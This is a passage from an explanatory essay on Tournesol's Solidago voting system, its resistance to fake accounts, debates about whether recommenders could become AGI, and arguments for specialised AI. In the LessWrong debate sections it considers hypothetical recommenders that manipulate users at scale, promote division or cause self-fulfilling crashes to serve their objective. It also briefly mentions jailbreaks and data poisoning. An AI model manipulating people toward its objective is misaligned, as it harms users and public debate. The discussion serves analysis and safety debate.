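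Suppose ten fully trusted users give a video 80 on a common scale, and an attacker with 100 fake accounts gives it 0. The fake accounts have no trust. Solidago allows them 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3 votes in total, so each counts 0.03. The result depends heavily on how the votes are combined:

| Rule | Video's score |
|---|---|
| Plain average of all 110 accounts | 7 |
| Average weighted by voting rights | 62 |
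| Median weighted by voting rights | 80 |
| 20% quantile weighted by voting rights | 0 |

Limiting the votes undoes most of the attack, and taking the median undoes the rest. Tournesol uses a regularised 20% quantile rather than a plain median. This is roughly the score that a fifth of the votes fall below, pulled towards zero until enough people have voted. Hoang and colleagues chose a low quantile to favour videos that nearly everyone rates well over videos that half the users love and half detest.

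This choice makes it easier for fake accounts to lower a video's score. In the example, they hold 3 of 13 votes, or 23%, which is enough to bring a 20% quantile down to 0. With twenty trusted raters, they would hold 4 of 24 votes, or 17%, and the quantile would stay at 80. So the attack works only on videos with few trusted raters.

Promoting a bad video is much harder, since the attacker would need more than 80% of the votes. One fully trusted user who gives the video a low rating is enough to prevent that. If no trusted user has rated it, the fake accounts have two votes in total and no opposition, but the pull towards zero limits the displayed score to about 20 out of 100. This asymmetry probably suits a recommender, since missing a good video usually does less harm than spreading a dangerous one.

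The protection depends on keeping fake accounts untrusted. A trusted user who turned malicious could add at most four units of trust to the whole network by vouching for other accounts, no matter how many. The list of trusted domains is a weaker point, because anyone able to create addresses at one of them, for instance by hacking it, would get a full vote for each address.

The bound on averages also applies to Tournesol. The platform works with one number per video instead of a trillion parameters, and it tries to keep the share of liars small, but liars can still shift the result because honest users disagree.

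### Testing, size and uptake

Hoang and colleagues tested Solidago on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. Tight limits on each user's influence made the scores more resistant to attack but less accurate when most users were honest. The researchers assumed that every simulated user with a trusted email address was trustworthy, so they did not test the effect of a compromised email domain. The real platform has no true scores to check against. The team did not survey users, although several active ones said the new scores reflected their views better.

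By September 2024, Tournesol had more than 10,000 active users, who had made over 190,000 comparisons of over 35,000 videos. This public dataset is substantial, but each video appears in only about 11 comparisons on average. In 2021, Hoang and colleagues found that a few contributors had provided most of the data.

In 2022, Hoang told VentureBeat that lack of data was "by far" the main limitation. Recent usage figures do not suggest rapid growth. The Chrome version of Tournesol's browser extension had 4,000 users in April 2025. The Firefox version had 1,916 in October 2025 and 1,707 in May 2026, according to its page in the add-on store. These numbers do not measure the whole community, because people can contribute without the extension. The developers were still updating the extension in May 2026.

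Security itself slows growth, because a platform that gives new accounts little say offers newcomers less reason to join. Comparisons are also tiring, since people have to think about two videos at once. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) propose adding quick ratings of single videos. Their model treats each rating as a comparison with an imaginary video on the borderline between good and bad. In simulations with a fixed amount of human effort, combining ratings and comparisons worked better than using either alone when the ranking of the best videos mattered most and the software chose which of those videos to compare. This would get more useful information from each contributor's effort, but it would not necessarily attract new contributors.

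No platform appears to have adopted Tournesol's scores. The extension displays the recommendations on YouTube's home page, but it does so in the user's browser, without YouTube's involvement. Hoang told VentureBeat that persuading large companies would be "a huge challenge". The closest thing a platform has adopted is Twitter's system, now called Community Notes, which began in 2021 and lets users vote on which explanatory notes to show beside posts. It shows that a large company will sometimes let users' votes decide what appears. However, Hoang and colleagues cite evidence that the notes arrived too slowly to curb misinformation, and reports that organised groups had infiltrated the system.

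### Whose judgements count

Tournesol offers a partial answer to the commenter who said that any ideology could claim an aligned recommender would spread its ideas. The contributors, rather than Hoang, decide which videos are good, and the low quantile makes it hard for one faction to promote something that others dislike. The same rule could work against Hoang's own hopes, because a video about animal suffering might save many animals and still score badly if a fifth of the raters object to it.

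The team also decides how much each contributor's vote counts. It maintains the list of trusted domains by hand, and the 2021 paper acknowledges that relying on email addresses excludes most potential contributors. The team chose the criteria, which include "diversity and inclusion" and "encourages better habits". These choices are not neutral, but critics can inspect them because the code and the public comparisons are open to anyone. Users can also change how much each criterion affects their own recommendations. YouTube offers less transparency and control.

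Contributors are unlikely to be representative of YouTube's viewers. The 2021 paper predicted that young, technology-minded men would be over-represented, and proposed giving more weight to under-represented groups and, on technical subjects, to experts. Hoang told VentureBeat in 2022 that the team was still exploring both ideas. The voting rights in the 2024 description of Solidago include neither. Both would raise the original question again, because someone would have to decide which groups are under-represented and who is an expert.

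Shah raised a different worry about recommenders trained on people's considered judgements. He imagined a company that collects thousands of such judgements and trains a model to predict the rest. With too little data, the model might give high scores to something terrible it had never seen, such as posts encouraging suicide. If the raters were unusual, the model might remove the "mindless fun" other people wanted. And if people are bad at judging what is good for them, they might reject everything fun and then stop using the product.

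Solidago avoids the first of these failures because it does not guess the scores of unrated videos. This leaves most YouTube videos without a score, and the team hopes to add such predictions later. Tournesol addresses the loss of fun with an optional "entertaining and relaxing" criterion. However, its main question is what should be recommended widely, which may put fun videos at a disadvantage, since someone may love a silly video without thinking that millions of people should see it. The experiment on ideal preferences suggests that people may accept some loss of fun if they feel their time is better spent. Tournesol has not tested whether its own recommendations have that effect.

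## Objections from researchers focused on general AI

Hoang's 2020 post claimed that recommender systems matter in themselves and that aligning them is the best preparation for AGI. People whose main concern is AGI mostly dispute the second claim.

### Could YouTube's recommender become an AGI?

If YouTube's algorithm could become an AGI, Tournesol would be an attempt to align an AGI directly. Hoang gave the algorithm a high probability of reaching AGI level within about ten years, according to *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk*, a 2021 post on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AGI. The post's author had at first dismissed the idea and still put the chance lower than Hoang did, but thought it deserved a public debate.

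The author reasoned that YouTube profits from better recommendations, so it has a motive to keep improving the underlying model. The model can learn from everything on the site, which shows almost every kind of human behaviour, and Google can afford to train very large models. A recommender that capable might start to shape the world to suit its objective. For example, it might show millions of people a video predicting that a stock will crash, and their selling would cause the crash.

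One commenter doubted that ordinary training would lead a model to make self-fulfilling predictions. Developers usually score a model on how well it predicts past data, which it cannot affect, so such predictions would not improve its score. The author agreed that the danger comes more from reinforcement learning, and outsiders do not know how much YouTube uses it.

Another commenter thought that an AGI-level recommender would cost more to run than it earned. OpenAI charged about 6 cents for GPT-3 to process 1,000 tokens (word fragments). Powerful AI would probably need models several orders of magnitude larger, which might raise the price to 6 cents per token. YouTube's creators, by comparison, earned 1 to 3 cents per advertisement viewed. The author replied that YouTube's own income was the relevant figure. The commenter then assumed that running costs were already within a factor of ten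 of revenue. On that assumption, a model a hundred times larger would pay for itself only if revenue grew about thirtyfold, and advertisers would pay that much more only if viewers bought that much more. The commenter was less sure by the end of the comment, because GPT-3 had been so much better than GPT-2, which was a hundredth of its size.

The same commenter thought it just as important that YouTube was not trying to build an AGI, and predicted that some other rich company with that goal would build one long before YouTube did. Events since then support this objection. The most capable general systems of 2026 are language models from companies that set out to build general AI. Google is one of them, and YouTube now uses its model, Gemini, to improve recommendations. Hoang expected general intelligence to develop from the recommender, but YouTube has instead added a language model to its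 recommender. The use of Gemini does weaken the objection about cost, since Google evidently finds a large model worth paying for somewhere in the process. Google may not need to run the model for every recommendation, because analysing each video once would be far cheaper.

Other readers asked how a system that can only recommend existing videos could become so powerful. Hoang had told the author that YouTube has so many videos that one probably comes close to meeting almost any broad request. The author still thought a rapid takeoff in AI capabilities would require the recommender to help human researchers design a more general AI, and was not sure enough relevant videos existed.

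Hoang uses the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system's goal does not limit its intelligence, to answer people who find a video recommender too trivial to be dangerous. The usual example is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Writing as len.hoang.lnh, he argued that anyone who accepts the thesis and fears AGI should fear the most sophisticated maximising algorithms, whatever they maximise, and that recommenders seemed to be the most sophisticated ones at the time.

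The orthogonality thesis is not enough to support Hoang's argument. It implies that a superintelligence could have the goal of maximising watch time, but not that training a system to maximise watch time will produce a superintelligence. Nor does it answer the objections about cost and competition, which concern what companies will build. Hoang is more persuasive when he borrows Yudkowsky's warning that the greatest danger of AI is people concluding too early that they understand it. Nobody can watch more than a small fraction of what YouTube's algorithm learns from, so outsiders have little basis for calling it unsophisticated or for predicting that it will become an AGI within ten years.

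### Do recommenders plan?

Shah thinks a recommender that never becomes an AGI does not pose a smaller version of the technical problem of AGI alignment. In his view, the core of that problem is that an AGI acts deliberately and makes plans in situations it has never met before, and recommenders do neither.

Vendrov called this the real crux. He answered that a small but growing fraction of recommenders use reinforcement learning, and that these can find and carry out complex new sequences of actions to pursue an objective. He added that they constantly face new situations because the world changes, whereas alignment researchers mostly worked with toy environments. Shah asked how he knew. Most reinforcement learning that Shah had seen looked like repeating whatever had worked before. He allowed that the very largest projects, such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go,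 might be exceptions.

These two descriptions predict different behaviour. Suppose people who watch one angry political video usually watch several more. A system that repeats what worked will recommend angry videos, and may learn which one suits each viewer. A system that plans could also work out that a more divided society would spend more time on YouTube, and promote division for that reason, even though it had never seen this happen. A commenter on *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk* drew much the same distinction, and the author replied that the simpler process could cause serious problems on its own.

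Hoang took a similar view in his comments on LessWrong. He guessed that YouTube's algorithm combined some reinforcement learning with a lot of supervised learning, which fits a model to past examples. He argued that supervised learning alone would be enough for "massive user manipulation at scale", because the algorithm learns which videos keep people on the site.

This is a fair reason to worry about recommenders, but it concedes much of Shah's objection. If the harm requires no planning, people could prevent it without learning how to control a system that plans. Hoang himself says the two properties of an algorithm he would stress most are long-term planning and the quality of its model of the world. Vendrov gave no example of a deployed recommender that plans in Shah's sense. Meanwhile, companies have built language-model agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so researchers can now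 study planning in systems much closer to AGI than a video recommender.

### Does the work transfer?

Shah also argued that anyone whose main aim is AGI alignment should do whatever addresses it best, which he did not expect to be work on recommenders. He granted that the skills overlap but thought this rarely changes the conclusion, since a person with the right skills for recommenders could often apply them to AGI directly. He did not object to people working on recommenders for their own sake, given how many people use them.

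Vendrov saw aligning recommenders and aligning general AI as complementary. He suggested trying iterated amplification on recommenders. In this general alignment scheme, a model learns to imitate a person who has copies of the model as assistants. If it worked, users would benefit at once, and either way the experiment would help show whether the scheme was viable.

Hoang's argument that work on recommender systems would provide practice and recruits is harder for Shah to dismiss, because it treats alignment partly as a problem of persuading companies and enlisting thousands of people. A campaign to change YouTube's objective could teach lessons about both, even if the algorithm is simple. But this argument was stronger in 2020, when AGI seemed remote to most people. Campaigners can now practise persuading the companies that build general models, and recruits can see the problem in products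 they use every day.

Tournesol's data might also be useful to AGI researchers. *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk* suggests using it as a benchmark for value learning, the attempt to infer people's values from their choices and judgements. Researchers could also train a model to predict experts' recommendations and then inspect what it had learned. The data would also help researchers choose realistic assumptions, since real contributors make mistakes and some may attack the system.

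The author made all of this conditional on Tournesol's success, and expected a dataset of unprecedented size. The dataset is already large enough for some of these experiments. But companies that train language models also collect comparisons, and theirs are between answers from the models that AGI researchers most want to align. Tournesol's main advantage is that anyone can study its data.

By 2024 the case made to readers focused on AGI had become more modest. A LessWrong contributor who was new to the subject, and whose draft Hoang had commented on, argued that the community was probably neglecting recommenders. The contributor worried that bad recommendations could leave the public and politicians badly informed, leading politicians to make catastrophic decisions about advanced AI. Important subjects can go unnoticed even when nobody lies about them. The contributor's example was a report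 from the UN's climate panel that, by their account, got no visibility because it came out as the footballer Lionel Messi moved to Paris Saint-Germain.

Hoang had earlier made a similar argument using the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, something that makes a catastrophe more likely without being one itself. If everyone were following political scandals during a deadly pandemic, they would respond to the pandemic less well. Shah's point about planning does not affect this argument, which does not require recommenders to resemble AGI. But it depends on how much recommenders worsen public understanding, and neither Hoang nor the LessWrong contributor estimated that. One reader of the 2024 post also asked how tractable the problem was, given that Tournesol had fairly mature software and still struggled to grow. Another suggested helping the European Union enforce its Digital Services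 Act, which regulates online platforms, because the enforcement team was understaffed.

The 2024 contributor called work on recommenders a viable option for people who expect AGI to take more than ten years, presumably because better public debate takes a long time to change what governments do. In 2021, by contrast, Hoang thought YouTube was urgent partly because AGI might arrive through it within about ten years.

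### What happened to the forecasts

In their 2019 book, El Mhamdi and Hoang put the probability of human-level AI by 2025 at at least 1%. They based this on surveys of experts, the track record of expert predictions and some theoretical considerations, and called the estimate very conservative. They thought even 1% was "definitely sufficient to be extremely worried".

No AI system clearly matched people at most intellectual tasks by the end of 2025, but this is very weak evidence against Hoang and El Mhamdi's forecast. Someone who gave human-level AI a 1% chance of arriving by then gave this outcome a 99% chance, and someone who gave it 0.1% gave this outcome 99.9%. The outcome therefore favours the more sceptical forecaster by a factor of only about 1.01. The forecast was useful mainly against people who thought human-level AI too remote a possibility to consider, and progress in general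 models since 2019 has made that position much harder to defend.

Hoang's forecast about YouTube runs until about 2031, so it could still come true. Somebody may well build an AGI by then, but the evidence so far suggests that it is unlikely to develop from a video recommender.

AI assistants make it harder to say whether Hoang or Shah was right. People now ask chatbots what to read and which product to buy, so chatbots do part of a recommender's job. This supports Hoang's view that algorithms would take over more of the flow of information, and it means that AGI companies must decide what people should see. It also supports Shah's advice, because working on the general model may now be the best way to influence that decision.

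In 2021, Shah argued that a system that polarises people as a side effect of seeking engagement is very different from a tool designed to persuade. He was not at all confident that engagement ranking polarised people, but he was confident that people could eventually build effective persuasion tools if they tried. He was less sure that they would try, and he thought AI might help fact-checkers at least as much as propagandists. His distinction matters more for assistants than it did for recommenders. If a company paid to have an assistant favour its products, that assistant would be a persuasion tool, and experiments on engagement ranking would provide little evidence about its effects.

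### The later case for specialised AI

Hoang and El Mhamdi have since challenged the goal of building general AI. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) argues that generality makes AI systems harder to audit and secure, and that companies and governments should prefer specialised ones.

In 2025, Hoang and El Mhamdi defined a system as general if outside users can ask it to do many different tasks. Its internal complexity does not matter, so a system with trillions of parameters is specialised if it only recommends content. Hoang had earlier suggested on LessWrong that YouTube's algorithm was already quite general, because it handles sound, images, text, captions and translation. Under the 2025 definition it is specialised, but this has not made it safe. The paper warns that a recommender can threaten democracies merely by suggesting content,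 if people act on the hate speech it amplifies.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts models that predict the structure of many kinds of molecules as general-purpose, because people can adapt them to a variety of tasks. A definition based on the number of services a model offers could class the same models as highly specialised.

El-Mhamdi and his co-authors first deal with arguments for generality. Narrow, repetitive work bores and harms people, but they see no reason to think it harms software. The statistical argument is more serious. It starts from Stein's paradox, which concerns the estimation of several unrelated quantities at once. Suppose someone measures *p* such quantities, each with an independent, normally distributed error of variance 1. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement, *x*. But if *p* is at least 3, multiplying every measurement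 by

1 − (p − 2) / Σx²

gives a lower expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. With ten measurements whose squares add up to 40, the factor is 0.8, so every estimate moves 20% closer to zero. Some individual estimates may get worse, but the total error falls on average. Learning from pooled data can therefore beat learning from each dataset separately. Recommenders rely on the same idea when they use the tastes of similar viewers to predict what one person will like.

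The paper replies that pooling can require much more computing power and that the theorem assumes honest data. Once a system pools everyone's data, someone who submits false data to one part of it can affect the results everywhere else. This reply is good where attackers can easily contribute data, as on YouTube, but weaker where a developer can check the sources.

Hoang and El Mhamdi's positive case begins with their earlier claim that larger models are more vulnerable, which the poisoning experiments support only in part. They add that a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) gives attackers more room for jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model break its rules.

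Their engineering argument is stronger. Programmers build complex software from modules, each with a narrow job that they can test separately. SHA-256, a function that computes a short fingerprint of any file, has one job, which has let researchers study it for decades. Modules also let engineers apply the principle of least privilege, giving each part only the access it needs. El-Mhamdi and colleagues write that, by this principle, a model in use should typically have no access to the internet, files, webcam or keyboard.

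Companies now sell agents that are useful because they can browse the web and edit files, and users would lose those abilities by following the advice. This loss does not refute the security argument, since an attacker who takes control of such an agent can do more damage than one who fools a chatbot. A compromise is to give a general model one narrow job with limited access. The resulting product is specialised under the paper's definition and gains most of the benefits of least privilege, although any poisoning of the underlying model remains.

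The economic argument for specialised AI is less convincing. Adam Smith showed that dividing the work in a pin factory raised output, and David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. These results support assigning tasks carefully, but they don't justify building workers who can do only one thing. Ricardo's result also depends on scarcity, because the better producer cannot make everything at once. A company can copy a general model as often as its computing power allows, so a specialised model has to be cheaper or better to be worth using.

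*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that models that are too costly or inaccurate in the areas that matter will lose out to systems better suited to those areas. It also notes that some large models send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters. This suggests that specialisation helps inside a model. But users can still ask such a model to do almost anything, so it remains general in the sense that worries El-Mhamdi and colleagues.

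The 2025 paper also asks developers to specify what each system does and cannot safely do, if possible precisely enough to prove that the software complies. The authors admit that this is extremely hard for content recommendation, because the task is complex and people disagree about what the system should show. They propose specifying who decides and how, as a constitution sets out how to change the law without fixing every law in advance. Solidago is one of their examples. This proposal applies to general assistants as well as recommenders and does not require anyone to give up general models.

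Hoang and El Mhamdi argued earlier that a safety measure must not greatly reduce the performance of the most powerful algorithms. By that reasoning, persuading companies to give up general models would be very difficult. Specialisation meets this condition where a narrow system performs as well as a general one. In other cases, getting companies to switch would probably take regulation. El Mhamdi and colleagues complain that the European Union's AI Act, after intense lobbying, restricts some specialised models more than general ones. They compare this to giving a family doctor more freedom to operate on an eye than an eye surgeon has.
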